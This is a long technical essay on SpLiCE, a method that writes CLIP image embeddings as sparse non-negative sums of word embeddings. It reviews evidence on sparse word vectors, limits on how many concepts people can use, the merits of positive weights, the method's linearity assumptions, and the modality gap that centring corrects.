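Most of the early evidence that sparse codes are easier to read comes from research on words. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) used essentially the same objective as SpLiCE, but learned the atoms as well as the weights. Their data recorded which words occur together and which documents they occur in, across a large collection of web pages. They compared the resulting word vectors, called NNSE, with those from singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress such data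 into dense vectors with positive and negative entries. When both methods used 300 dimensions, the average word had 29 nonzero weights in NNSE and 300 in SVD.

The word "pear" illustrates the difference. The words most strongly associated with its largest SVD dimension include "action", "records" and "government". Its largest NNSE dimension includes "raspberry", "peach", "pear" and "mango", and a weaker one includes "birch", "fir" and "spruce", presumably because pears grow on trees.

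Murphy and colleagues measured this with word intrusion, the test that Faruqui and colleagues later adopted. Murphy's version used five top words from a dimension instead of four, plus an intruder that ranked in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of another. Three online workers answered each question, and their majority answer was correct 92% of the time for NNSE and 46% for SVD, compared with 17% for guessing.

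That is a big gap, but NNSE differs from SVD in being both sparse and non-negative, so we can't tell from the test which property helped. The experiment by Faruqui and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, isolates sparsity better because their weights could be negative. But it was small, with three judges and 100 questions for each type of vector, and it covered only the dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary.

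A larger test gave their method much less credit. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 units on 300-dimensional word vectors. Its activations lie between 0 and 1, and besides limiting each unit's average activation, training penalises a(1 − a) for every activation a, which pushes values towards one end or the other. They sampled 300 dimensions at random from each set of vectors and had three online workers answer each question. The table gives the share of intruders found, where guessing would score 20%:

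| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Sparsity can't explain why SPINE's vectors were more readable than the older method's, because they were less sparse. When Xia and Zhu ran both methods, SPINE's vectors were 85% zeros and the older method's were 90%. Tuning may be part of the reason. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of how well the top words on a dimension fit together, whereas the older method's settings came from a word-similarity task. They also tried an l1 penalty in their own autoencoder, but it reached similar coherence only with much worse reconstruction.

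Readable dimensions may not be reproducible either. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and report an overlap of only 7% between the top five dimensions. They don't explain how they matched dimensions across the two runs, so the exact figure is hard to interpret. SpLiCE avoids the reproducibility problem because its dictionary is fixed.

All these intrusion tests measure whether one dimension has a clear meaning, not whether the description of a word is short enough to use. A SPINE vector with 85% zeros has about 150 active units, which is too many concepts to read through to understand one word.

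### How many concepts people can use

Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts per image. They support this range by claiming that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts and that people describe concepts and objects with up to 20 properties, but the studies behind both claims measured something rather different.

The figure of 32 comes from *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a study with 125 online participants. Three groups marked each concept in a list of 8, 16 or 32 as present or absent in an image. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four possible classes, and the participants guessed which class a model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

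| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy of predicted class | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row takes the class with the highest score as the prediction. People took more time on longer lists and missed more concepts, but there is no threshold at 32, which was just the longest list in this part of the study. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. The number of concepts made almost no difference to predicting the model's output.

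Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each was correct. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Participants were weighing length against correctness, and according to the study, developers debugging a model might choose differently.

The task was also harder than reading a SpLiCE decomposition, which lists only the concepts with nonzero weight. Participants had to check the image for every concept on their list, including absent ones. People may well handle more concepts when they only have to read them.

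The claim about 20 properties rests on studies in which people list the features of a word, such as "has fur" and "barks" for a dog. Murphy and colleagues had cited the same studies more carefully, saying that aggregate descriptions, which combine many people's answers, usually have about 10 to 20 characteristics. These totals depend heavily on the rules for counting.

In one of the studies, *Semantic feature production norms for a large set of objects and events*, Vinson and Vigliocco (2008) had 20 students list features for each of 456 words. The average number of different features per word ranged from 22 to 34 across categories, above the supposed limit of 20. But each student named far fewer on average. For animals, adding up the number of students who gave each feature yields 126 per word, or about six features per student.

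Another of the studies kept a feature only if at least 5 of 30 people named it. It averages 12.2 features per concept for the 415 concepts it shares with a newer collection, *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013), which averages 14.4 by the same rule. In the third study, *Prototypicality, distinctiveness, and intercorrelation*, Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to complete sentences such as "an owl has" for 64 items.

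Norms for pictures are closer to what SpLiCE does, and they contain fewer features per concept. In *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, people saw images of 995 objects, and each person had to list exactly five features. A comparison in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* gives an average of 6.7 features per concept for this collection and 13.8 to 16.9 for three collections based on other methods. But listing the properties of one object is a different task from naming everything in a photograph.

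The evidence favours short lists but doesn't establish a specific number of concepts. Using 10 to 30 is still reasonable, though a user who wants a quick description might prefer fewer than ten.

### Sparse descriptions and sparse classifiers

The figure of 32 also concerns a different kind of sparsity. The explanations in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* describe how a classifier uses concepts to recognise a class, while SpLiCE's weights describe one image. A linear classifier built on concept weights gives each class the score

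$$s=\beta_1w_1+\beta_2w_2+\dots+\beta_Kw_K$$

The weights w belong to the image and the coefficients β to the class. Either set can be sparse without the other.

A classifier with 100 classes and 15,000 concepts has 1.5 million coefficients. If an image has nonzero weights for only ten concepts, at most ten terms contribute to each class's score, so a person can check why the classifier chose "camel" for that image, even if every coefficient is nonzero. But to learn how the classifier recognises camels in general, the person would have to read all 15,000 coefficients for that class, unless the coefficients β are also sparse.

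A method can also score every image on every concept and then train a classifier that uses only ten of them per class. The rule for each class is then short, but the description of each image still includes every concept. A claim that a method uses "only ten concepts" could therefore mean ten per class or ten per image.

### Why one setting does not suit every image

A product photograph on a white background might need three concepts, while a photograph of a street market might need thirty. Murphy and colleagues similarly suggest that very specific words may need more properties than generic ones. TopK gives both photographs the same number of concepts, so it can add unnecessary concepts to the first description or omit useful ones from the second.

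With a fixed λ, the number of concepts can vary between images, and the example images from Bhalla and colleagues have between 7 and 20. But more complex images don't necessarily get more concepts. If an embedding of length one is an equal mixture of n perpendicular atoms, its match with each atom is 1/√n. With four atoms and λ = 0.25, each match is 0.5 and each weight is 0.25. With sixteen atoms and the same λ, each match is 0.25 and every weight is zero, so the image gets no description. Real atoms overlap, which softens this effect because related concepts raise each other's matches.

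If the method required every reconstruction to be equally close to the original embedding, as in the original l0 problem, it would use more concepts for complicated images. It would also use more for images that the vocabulary describes badly, because it would keep adding loosely related words until the reconstruction was close enough.

BatchTopK sparse autoencoders keep the largest activations across a whole batch of images, so some images can use more units than others. This flexibility may partly explain why BatchTopK beat plain TopK in the comparison by Kubaty and colleagues, though BatchTopK was also trained with fewer active units.

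Setting the number of concepts too low removes the weaker ones first. In the foal example, if the atoms were perpendicular, raising λ by 0.03 would remove "beach sand" and leave "wild horses", "blackandwhite bw" and "mare". The description would still identify the animals but not where they are. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues more generally that simplifying an explanation inevitably makes it less faithful to the model's internal computation.

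Standard classification tests can easily miss this kind of loss. Bhalla and colleagues took a probe trained on the original embeddings of CIFAR100, where each picture has one label, and tested it on reconstructions from three concepts. Its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Three concepts may be enough to identify the main object even when they omit everything else in the picture.

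## Why allow only positive weights

If a decomposition gives "beach" a weight of 0.3, a reader can assume the photograph contains something beach-like. A weight of −0.3 is harder to interpret. It might mean there is no beach, or that another atom added too much beach and this one subtracts some. SpLiCE and most sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by requiring every weight to be zero or more. This makes the decomposition easier to interpret but less expressive.

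### The argument from parts

The classic case for positive weights comes from *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999), which looked for 49 atoms that could rebuild all 2,429 face images in a set, each 19 by 19 pixels. It compared principal components analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers in both atoms and weights, with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows them in neither.

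Some of the PCA atoms looked like distorted whole faces. PCA rebuilds a face by adding and subtracting many atoms, so much of what one atom adds, another removes. The NMF atoms looked like mouths, noses and other parts. NMF only adds atoms, so one atom can't remove unwanted pixels in another, and an atom works best when it contains only pixels that tend to occur together.

NMF also worked on text. It learned 200 groups of related words from the word counts of encyclopedia articles. It represented the article on the US Constitution by adding a group that included "supreme" and "court" to one that included "president" and "congress".

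Positive weights don't guarantee useful parts, however. In *Non-negative sparse coding*, Hoyer (2002) made 3 × 3 pixel pictures from ten known features, six single bars and four double bars. Given ten atoms, NMF didn't even find all the single bars. The six single bars can rebuild every picture perfectly, so adding the double bars doesn't reduce NMF's error. Hoyer then added an l1 penalty on the weights and recovered all ten features. The penalty favors learning the double bars because, with atoms of length one, a double bar needs one weight of 2.4, while building it from two single bars needs two weights of 1.7.

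The argument applies only partly to CLIP. Lee and Seung's atoms have no negative entries, so once one atom brightens a pixel, no other atom can darken it. CLIP's atoms have both positive and negative coordinates, so they can cancel each other even when all the weights are positive.

Even with positive weights, the atoms in SpLiCE's dictionary can cancel out. SpLiCE subtracts the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then rescales the result to length one. The vectors add up to zero before rescaling, so weighting each of the 15,000 atoms by its length before rescaling produces the zero vector. A sum of ten atoms allows much less cancellation, so SpLiCE needs sparsity as well as positive weights for its concepts to work like parts.

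### What a negative weight leaves unclear

Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, rebuilt word vectors from other word vectors, much as SpLiCE rebuilds image embeddings from words, but allowed negative weights. The dictionary has 3,000 common words and 11 grammatical atoms, such as one based on the average of all nouns. A randomly selected example begins:

$$\text{carbon}\approx 0.79\,\text{nitrogen}-0.38\,\text{capitalisation}+0.30\,\text{fossil}-0.21\,\text{noun}+0.16\,\text{adjective}+\dots$$

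Nine of the 20 terms in the full equation are words, including "wood", "atoms" and "greenhouse", and all nine have positive weights that make sense as associations with "carbon". The seven negative weights are all on grammatical atoms. The one on capitalisation presumably means that people rarely write "carbon" with a capital letter. But the weight on the noun atom is −0.21, even though "carbon" is a noun.

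The negative weight on the noun atom for "carbon" has two possible explanations. Templeton subtracts the average vector from every word's vector, so the weight might mean that "carbon" is less noun-like than the average word. Templeton also makes the grammatical atoms perpendicular to each other, which may have removed part of what the noun atom originally represented. Someone who sees only the equation can't tell that the weight needs explaining, or which explanation is right.

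Negative numbers are easier to understand as coefficients in a classifier than as weights in a decomposition. Templeton trained a classifier to recognise positive film reviews, and its largest coefficients include −157 for "dreadful" and 150 for "fabulous". The minus sign means that "dreadful" counts against a positive verdict. But if the weights can be negative too, a negative weight on "dreadful" counts in favour of one, so the reader has to keep track of both signs.

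### Opposites and negations in CLIP

Negative weights are hard to interpret because subtracting a concept does not generally produce its opposite. Bhalla and colleagues point out that most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite in the way that "day" has "night". CLIP also does not represent antonyms as opposites. Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1, but the mean cosine of Bhalla and colleagues' 71 antonym pairs, which come from a dataset about the states of objects, is 0.14 even after centring. For concepts paired with their own "not" forms, the mean is 0.61.

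If "hot" and "cold" are a typical pair of opposites, their embeddings have a cosine of 0.14 after centring, so subtracting "hot" moves an embedding slightly away from "cold". The cosine varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so subtraction may help a little for some of them. But two words whose embeddings point in exactly opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, which is about five standard deviations below the mean.

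Subtracting one word's atom from another's can still be useful. If the atoms for "cold" and "hot" have a cosine of 0.14, "cold" minus "hot" has a cosine of 0.66 with "cold" and −0.66 with "hot", so it captures the contrast between them. Similarly, in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The antonym test is a good reason not to read a single negative weight as the opposite concept, but it doesn't show that every subtraction is meaningless.

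The "not" test is evidence about CLIP's text encoder rather than about subtraction. On average, a concept is closer to its own negation than a photograph in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned images, is to its caption. Adding atoms such as "not dog" to the dictionary therefore wouldn't work as a way to express absence with positive weights, because such an atom would mostly add more of the concept "dog".

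### What happens when SpLiCE can subtract

Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with negative weights allowed. The reconstructions were slightly closer to the original embeddings, as expected when more solutions are possible, but the concepts matched human captions less well.

They measured the match by embedding the words of each caption and computing the Hausdorff distance between those words and all the concepts with nonzero weights. This is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other, so a single concept far from every caption word can determine the score.

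I don't think this result says much about whether negative weights are readable.

Bhalla and colleagues explain that negative weights often fall on things that aren't in the image, which captions are unlikely to mention. But the measure ignores the sign, so if a desert photograph has a weight of −0.1 on "snow", it counts the same as a positive weight. Their explanation even gives some support to the idea that negative weights indicate absence. A fairer test would score only the positive weights in both versions.

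In a user study by Bhalla and colleagues, participants saw 20 ImageNet images and rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the images and more informative than those of IP-OMP, which allows negative weights. However, IP-OMP also uses a dictionary designed for the classification task, so the study can't show how much the signs of the weights mattered.

### The concept cone

The set of all vectors that a dictionary can build with non-negative weights is its concept cone, a term from Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*:

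$$\mathcal{C}=\{w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_Kc_K \;:\; w_i\ge 0\}$$

In the two-dimensional example with "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. Adding "dog on beach" at (0.6, 0.8) doesn't enlarge the cone, because that atom is already inside it. It only lets some vectors be written as sums of fewer atoms, as the double bars do in Hoyer's experiment.

Rocchi and colleagues observe that sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models both learn such cones. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those scores. A sigmoid function keeps each score between 0 and 1. A sparse autoencoder usually uses a ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. Both methods therefore pair directions with non-negative numbers, but the bottleneck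 model learns directions that help predict labels, while the autoencoder learns directions that help rebuild embeddings.

This gives a way to compare the two kinds of model, since one dictionary can rebuild another's concept exactly only if the concept lies in its cone. But the autoencoder adds up its atoms to produce a reconstruction, whereas the bottleneck model's classifier uses the scores directly and doesn't need the sum. If a bottleneck model was trained on labels of present and absent concepts, a score near zero predicts that the concept is absent. A zero weight in SpLiCE, however, may only mean that another atom already covers the concept.

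### Embeddings outside the cone

Suppose the dictionary contains only "dog" and "dog on beach", and the embedding (0, 1) comes from a photograph of an empty beach. With signed weights, 1.25 of "dog on beach" minus 0.75 of "dog" rebuilds it exactly. Non-negative weights can't, because the embedding lies outside the cone. The closest non-negative approximation is 0.8 of "dog on beach", or (0.48, 0.64). It leaves 36% of the embedding's squared length unexplained and includes a dog in the description of a photograph that has none.

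The remaining error is (−0.48, 0.36). Its dot product with "dog on beach" is zero, so changing that weight wouldn't help. Its dot product with "dog" is −0.48, so only subtracting "dog" would reduce the error. Likewise, in any number of dimensions, the remaining error at the closest point in the cone is perpendicular to every atom in use and has no positive dot product with any other atom. If every atom has a negative dot product with the embedding, all the weights are zero and the image gets no description.

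Deleting the negative weights from a signed solution gives a different answer from finding the best non-negative solution. In this example, deleting them would leave a weight of 1.25 on "dog on beach", which is 0.75 away from the embedding, compared with 0.6 for the best non-negative solution. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) also distinguishes non-negative sparse coding from removing the negative values of a signed code.

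A positive weight can also have the same effect as a negative one. Suppose the dictionary gains an "office" atom at (−1, 0), directly opposite "dog". Then 1.25 of "dog on beach" plus 0.75 of "office" reconstructs the empty beach exactly, although the photograph shows neither a dog nor an office. With signed weights, the reader could at least see the subtraction as a negative weight.

If SpLiCE's atoms span all 512 dimensions, their cone (the set of their non-negative combinations) contains every embedding. This is because positive weights on all the atoms can produce the zero vector, so the negative of any atom is a positive combination of the others. Positive weights can therefore reconstruct any embedding exactly, though perhaps only with thousands of concepts. The l1 penalty is what prevents a perfect reconstruction, and the sign constraint matters because it increases that penalty for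 some embeddings.

Centring the embeddings makes it possible to use only positive weights. Bhalla and colleagues found that, before centring, pairs of MSCOCO images had an average cosine similarity of around 0.3, as did pairs of captions, but the average between images and captions was close to zero. It would therefore have been hard to approximate image embeddings with positive combinations of text embeddings.

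### When positive weights make the answer unique

Requiring non-negative weights can leave an embedding with only one exact decomposition, even when the dictionary is overcomplete. *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) proves that if the dictionary meets a certain condition, a sufficiently sparse non-negative solution is the only non-negative solution. The required sparsity depends on a measure of how similar the atoms are.

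The condition is that some vector h has a positive dot product with every atom, so all the atoms lie on the same side of a plane through the origin. To see why this helps, take the dot product of h with an exact decomposition:

$$h\cdot z=w_1(h\cdot c_1)+w_2(h\cdot c_2)+\dots+w_K(h\cdot c_K)$$

The right side multiplies each non-negative weight by a fixed positive number, so it is a rescaled l1 norm. The left side is the same for every decomposition of z, so all non-negative decompositions of z have the same rescaled norm. If one of them is sparse enough to be the only solution with the smallest norm, it is the only non-negative decomposition of z.

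The dog and beach example shows why the atoms also have to be dissimilar enough. With h = (1, 1), the multipliers are 1 for "dog", 1 for "beach" and 1.4 for "dog on beach". The embedding (0.6, 0.8) has many non-negative decompositions, and the rescaled norm is 1.4 for all of them. Even the solution with one atom isn't unique, because "dog on beach" lies inside the cone of "dog" and "beach", which can always replace it.

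The result can be much stronger for other dictionaries. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) considers random dictionaries of zeros and ones, which meet the condition because their entries are never negative. With overwhelming probability, a non-negative solution is unique even when a fixed fraction of the weights are nonzero.

SpLiCE's centred dictionary doesn't meet the condition. Positive weights on all its atoms can produce the zero vector. The zero vector's dot product with any h is zero, so no h can have a positive dot product with every atom. Adding this combination to any exact decomposition leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an exact non-negative decomposition is never unique. Centring lets SpLiCE reach the image embeddings but removes this guarantee, so SpLiCE relies on the l1 penalty to select a decomposition.

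### What positive weights cannot express

The main objection to allowing only positive weights is that they cannot directly represent absence. A safety inspector might want to know that a worker in a photograph has no helmet. A zero weight on "helmet" could mean that the helmet is absent, but it could also mean that the decomposition used "hard hat" instead, or that the helmet was too small to overcome the sparsity penalty. Positive weights on words such as "empty", "bald" and "barefoot" can represent some absences, but most objects have no word for their absence.

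Opposites need separate atoms, so both can have positive weights at once. A description that includes both "day" and "night" might reflect a photograph taken at dusk, or it might be an error. A single signed weight on a day–night axis can't indicate both at once, which prevents this error but also makes it unable to represent a collage of day and night scenes.

People may still find signed methods readable, as they did in the user studies of CEDAR, the signed rotation by Kubaty and colleagues. But CEDAR names only the positive end of each axis, so these results are little evidence about negative weights unless many of the concepts shown had them. Templeton also reports favourable human evaluations. With about 20 nonzero weights per word, Templeton's vectors classified 86.5% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.4% for the original dense vectors. Signed weights can be useful, though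 none of these results isolates the effect of the sign.

A negative number is easier to interpret when the reader knows the baseline. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE to decompose CLIP's text embeddings before and after prompt training, and compares the weights. Each weight is non-negative, but the change in a weight can be negative, which means the decomposition contains less of that concept than before.

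Another option is to describe the two ends of an axis separately. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) fits words with non-negative weights to singular vectors, which are the main axes of a matrix inside CLIP. Fitting the opposite end of an axis this way would require new words, because the old ones couldn't be reused with negative weights. The same could be done for CEDAR's "lure" axis.

A method could also restrict only some of its weights. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2013) studies decompositions where some weights must be non-negative and the rest can have either sign. Its algorithms recovered the sparsest solution better with these partial constraints than with none. For images, weights could be non-negative for objects and have either sign for properties with a natural opposite, such as brightness. Someone would have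 to decide which concepts belong in which group.

To test whether negative weights are useful, one could run SpLiCE with and without them, using the same dictionary and the same number of concepts per image. People would then compare images with a strongly negative weight on "snow" to images with zero weight, without knowing which is which. If they find a consistent difference, the negative weights contain information people can interpret and SpLiCE discards. Otherwise, the small improvement in reconstruction probably doesn't justify having to explain what the minus signs mean.

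## How SpLiCE writes an image embedding as a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues start their account of SpLiCE by proving that a CLIP image embedding would be a sum of a few words with positive weights if five assumptions held. They give this proof because CLIP's training doesn't guarantee that an embedding is close to such a sum. Several of the method's weaknesses arise because some of these assumptions hold only approximately.

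### Five assumptions and a short proof

Imagine a complete description of a scene as a long list of numbers, ω, with one entry for every possible concept. An entry is zero if the concept is absent, and grows with the concept's prominence. A second list, ε, covers everything non-semantic, such as the camera's orientation and the lighting in a photograph, or the choice between two synonyms in a caption. Together, ω and ε determine an image, with embedding F(ω, ε), and a text, with embedding G(ω, ε). The assumptions are:

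1. Every scene contains few concepts, so at most α entries of ω are nonzero.
2. The encoders ignore ε, so the embeddings are simply F(ω) and G(ω).
3. F and G are linear, so the embedding of two concepts together is the sum of their separate embeddings.
4. The two encoders agree, so F(ω) = G(ω).
5. A scene with a single concept corresponds to a text with a single word.

Let eᵢ be the description that contains concept i at strength one and nothing else, and let cᵢ be the text embedding of the word for that concept. Any ω is a sum of such descriptions, so

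$$\begin{aligned}
F(\omega,\varepsilon) &= F(\omega_1e_1+\dots+\omega_ke_k) && \text{(assumption 2)}\\
&= \omega_1F(e_1)+\dots+\omega_kF(e_k) && \text{(assumption 3)}\\
&= \omega_1G(e_1)+\dots+\omega_kG(e_k) && \text{(assumption 4)}\\
&= \omega_1c_1+\dots+\omega_kc_k && \text{(assumption 5)}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is a sum of word embeddings weighted by the entries of ω. The weights are non-negative, and by assumption 1 at most α of them are nonzero.

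Bhalla and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that they hold exactly. The third can't hold exactly, because it implies that doubling every entry of ω doubles the embedding, and CLIP embeddings all have length one. The proof still works if the embedding is a rescaled linear function of ω, but then the weights only measure the concepts' relative prominence. The proof also shows only that the true concepts give one valid decomposition. An overcomplete dictionary allows many others, and a solver may return one of them instead.

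The second assumption partly conflicts with SpLiCE's own output. The lists for two of the example photographs include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which describe the camera's perspective and the colours. The assumption puts such information in ε, which the encoders are supposed to ignore. In practice, anything that has a word in the vocabulary counts as semantic. CLIP also seems to keep details that have no word. Bhalla and colleagues think these details are why sums of words often come no closer to the original embedding than sums of random vectors do.

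### Do CLIP embeddings add up?

Linearity is the most critical assumption, and Bhalla and colleagues tested it with the collages and joined captions described earlier. These are the results for all four datasets:

| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine with the joint embedding | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 44% |
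| MIT States | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 23% |

The weights are so close to one half partly by coincidence. The weights and cosine for ImageNet imply that the embeddings of two separate pictures have a cosine of about 0.33 with each other, so their sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.33) ≈ 1.63. If the collage's embedding were exactly this sum, rescaled to length one, each weight would be 1/1.63 ≈ 0.61. The fit is imperfect, with a cosine of 0.76, which lowers each weight to 0.61 × 0.76 ≈ 0.46.

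The cosine is a better measure, but its baseline isn't zero, because any two CLIP image embeddings tend to be somewhat similar. If the collage were unrelated to the two pictures and had a cosine of 0.33 with each, their best weighted sum would still have a cosine of about 0.4 with the collage. A cosine of 0.76 is about 60% of the way from that baseline to 1, which would mean perfect additivity.

In the caption test, the first caption gets more weight than the second, possibly because CLIP's text encoders give more weight to early text. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of long captions. Retrieval got worse across several CLIP variants, which indicates such a bias. This matters less for SpLiCE's dictionary, whose entries have at most two words.

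In a newer experiment, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*) tested additivity within a single scene. They used synthetic scenes with two objects, each defined by a combination of properties such as shape and colour. They computed a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, and did the same for each property. They then measured how much of the variance between scene embeddings the sums of these vectors explain. In a second version, they gave each object and property a separate vector for each of the two positions in the scene.

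| Encoder | Sum of objects | Sum of objects, by position | Sum of concepts | Sum of concepts, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 75% | 84% | 30% | 71% |
| Untrained, images | 47% | 53% | 14% | 34% |
| CLIP, texts | 90% | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Untrained, texts | 47% | 69% | 39% | 56% |

Uselis and colleagues emphasise their 71% figure for images and conclude that concepts explain most of the variance. The relevant figure for SpLiCE is probably 30%, because its dictionary has the same atom for "red" whether the red object is on the left or the right. Even 30% may be too high, since SpLiCE's atoms come from the text encoder, while Uselis and colleagues computed their vectors from the same kind of image they then explained. On the other hand, their scenes differ only in a few controlled properties. Natural photographs vary in their whole subject matter, which a list of words may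 capture better.

Treating a scene's embedding as a sum of whole-object vectors works well enough for editing the embedding. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added another's. For CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured shapes, a search with the edited embedding found the intended new scene essentially every time.

The earlier paper *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) found that CLIP's text embedding of a composite concept is often close to a sum of vectors, one for each component of the concept. But these vectors, which it calls "ideal words", are not the embeddings of any actual words. The result supports the third assumption more than the fifth, since SpLiCE must use the embeddings of real words.

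### The word list

Bhalla and colleagues filtered SpLiCE's vocabulary by limiting the cosine similarity between any two concepts to 0.9 and removing pornographic and similar captions. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its words' embeddings, since the two words can already represent it. The text encoder is less additive for the phrases that remain, such as "birthday party".

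Common words in web captions sometimes differ from the words a person would choose, because captions often contain brand names and photographers' tags. For example, SpLiCE lists "honda cbr", a motorcycle model, as the strongest concept for a picture whose other concepts include "police" and "motorists".

The exact source of the captions seems to matter little. Bhalla and colleagues built a second list of 10,000 words in the same way from the captions of MSCOCO, a much smaller collection of photographs. On CIFAR100, its zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction were almost identical to those of the 10,000 words from LAION. They also tried a list that earlier work had obtained by asking a language model for concepts useful in classification, and it did significantly worse on both measures. That list may differ from SpLiCE's in size and phrasing as well as origin, so the test doesn't show which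 difference is responsible.

### The modality gap

The fourth assumption, that the two encoders agree, fails in a way that would ruin the method if SpLiCE didn't correct for it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the two averages:

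$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

where xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yᵢ that of its caption. For 5,000 pairs from MSCOCO, the length of Δ was 0.82. This is large for vectors of length one, where two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart.

Bhalla and colleagues' measurements on OpenCLIP give a similar result. They found average cosines of about 0.3 within each modality and close to zero between the two. For vectors of length one, the average cosine within a large group equals the squared length of the group's mean. The two means therefore have squared lengths of about 0.3 and are roughly perpendicular, so they are about √(0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 0.77 apart.

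Liang and colleagues found that the gap begins before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone around one direction. For a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, and a narrow cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise. Each random initialisation produces a different cone, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start out apart. Training then keeps them apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature in the loss.

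Other researchers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without different initial cones or the other suspected causes, and a gap remained at the end of training. It concludes that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates from the literature, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and information bias in the training data. Researchers do agree that the gap exists, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in models of this type.

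Whatever causes the gap, SpLiCE corrects it with a single shift, which works only if the gap is mostly a constant difference between the two kinds of embedding. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that the gap also shows up in individual coordinates, some of which respond mainly to images and others mainly to text. They deleted the 426 coordinates they had classed as image-dominant from a CLIP model with 1,024. Accuracy on an image classification task fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, but deleting 426 random coordinates lowered it almost as much, to 75.7%. Their measure also uses uncentred embeddings, so a coordinate can count as image-dominant just because the image mean is large there, which a constant shift would also produce. The gap may well be more complicated than one shift, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

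### Why the gap blocks a non-negative fit

A simplified model shows how much damage the gap does. Suppose every word embedding is a mixture of a direction t, which all texts share, and a direction dᵢ of its own:

$$c_i=a\,t+b\,d_i,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

An image with n equally strong concepts has the embedding

$$z=a\,s+b\,\frac{d_1+\dots+d_n}{\sqrt n}$$

where s is the direction that all images share. Assume that all these directions are perpendicular. The best non-negative sum gives the n correct words equal weights. Each word also contributes its share of t, which the image doesn't contain and which positive weights can't cancel. The shares of t all point the same way and add up in full, while the perpendicular directions dᵢ partly spread out. The cosine between the best sum and the image is therefore

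$$\frac{b^2}{\sqrt{na^2+b^2}}$$

With a² = 0.3, as Bhalla and colleagues' cosines suggest, this is 0.70 for one concept, 0.51 for four and 0.36 for ten. The fit worsens as the description becomes more complete, even though every word in it is correct. With signed weights, a solver could remove the surplus of t by subtracting words unrelated to the picture, but this would make the description unreadable. Without the shared parts a t and a s, the fit would be perfect for any number of concepts.

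### Subtracting two means

SpLiCE removes the shared parts by subtracting a separate mean from each side. From the image embedding it subtracts μ_img, the average embedding of the images in MSCOCO's training set. From each word's embedding it subtracts μ_con, the average over its own vocabulary. It then rescales every result to length one:

$$z=\frac{z_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\|z_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{img}}\|},\qquad c_i=\frac{g_i-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\|g_i-\mu_{\text{con}}\|}$$

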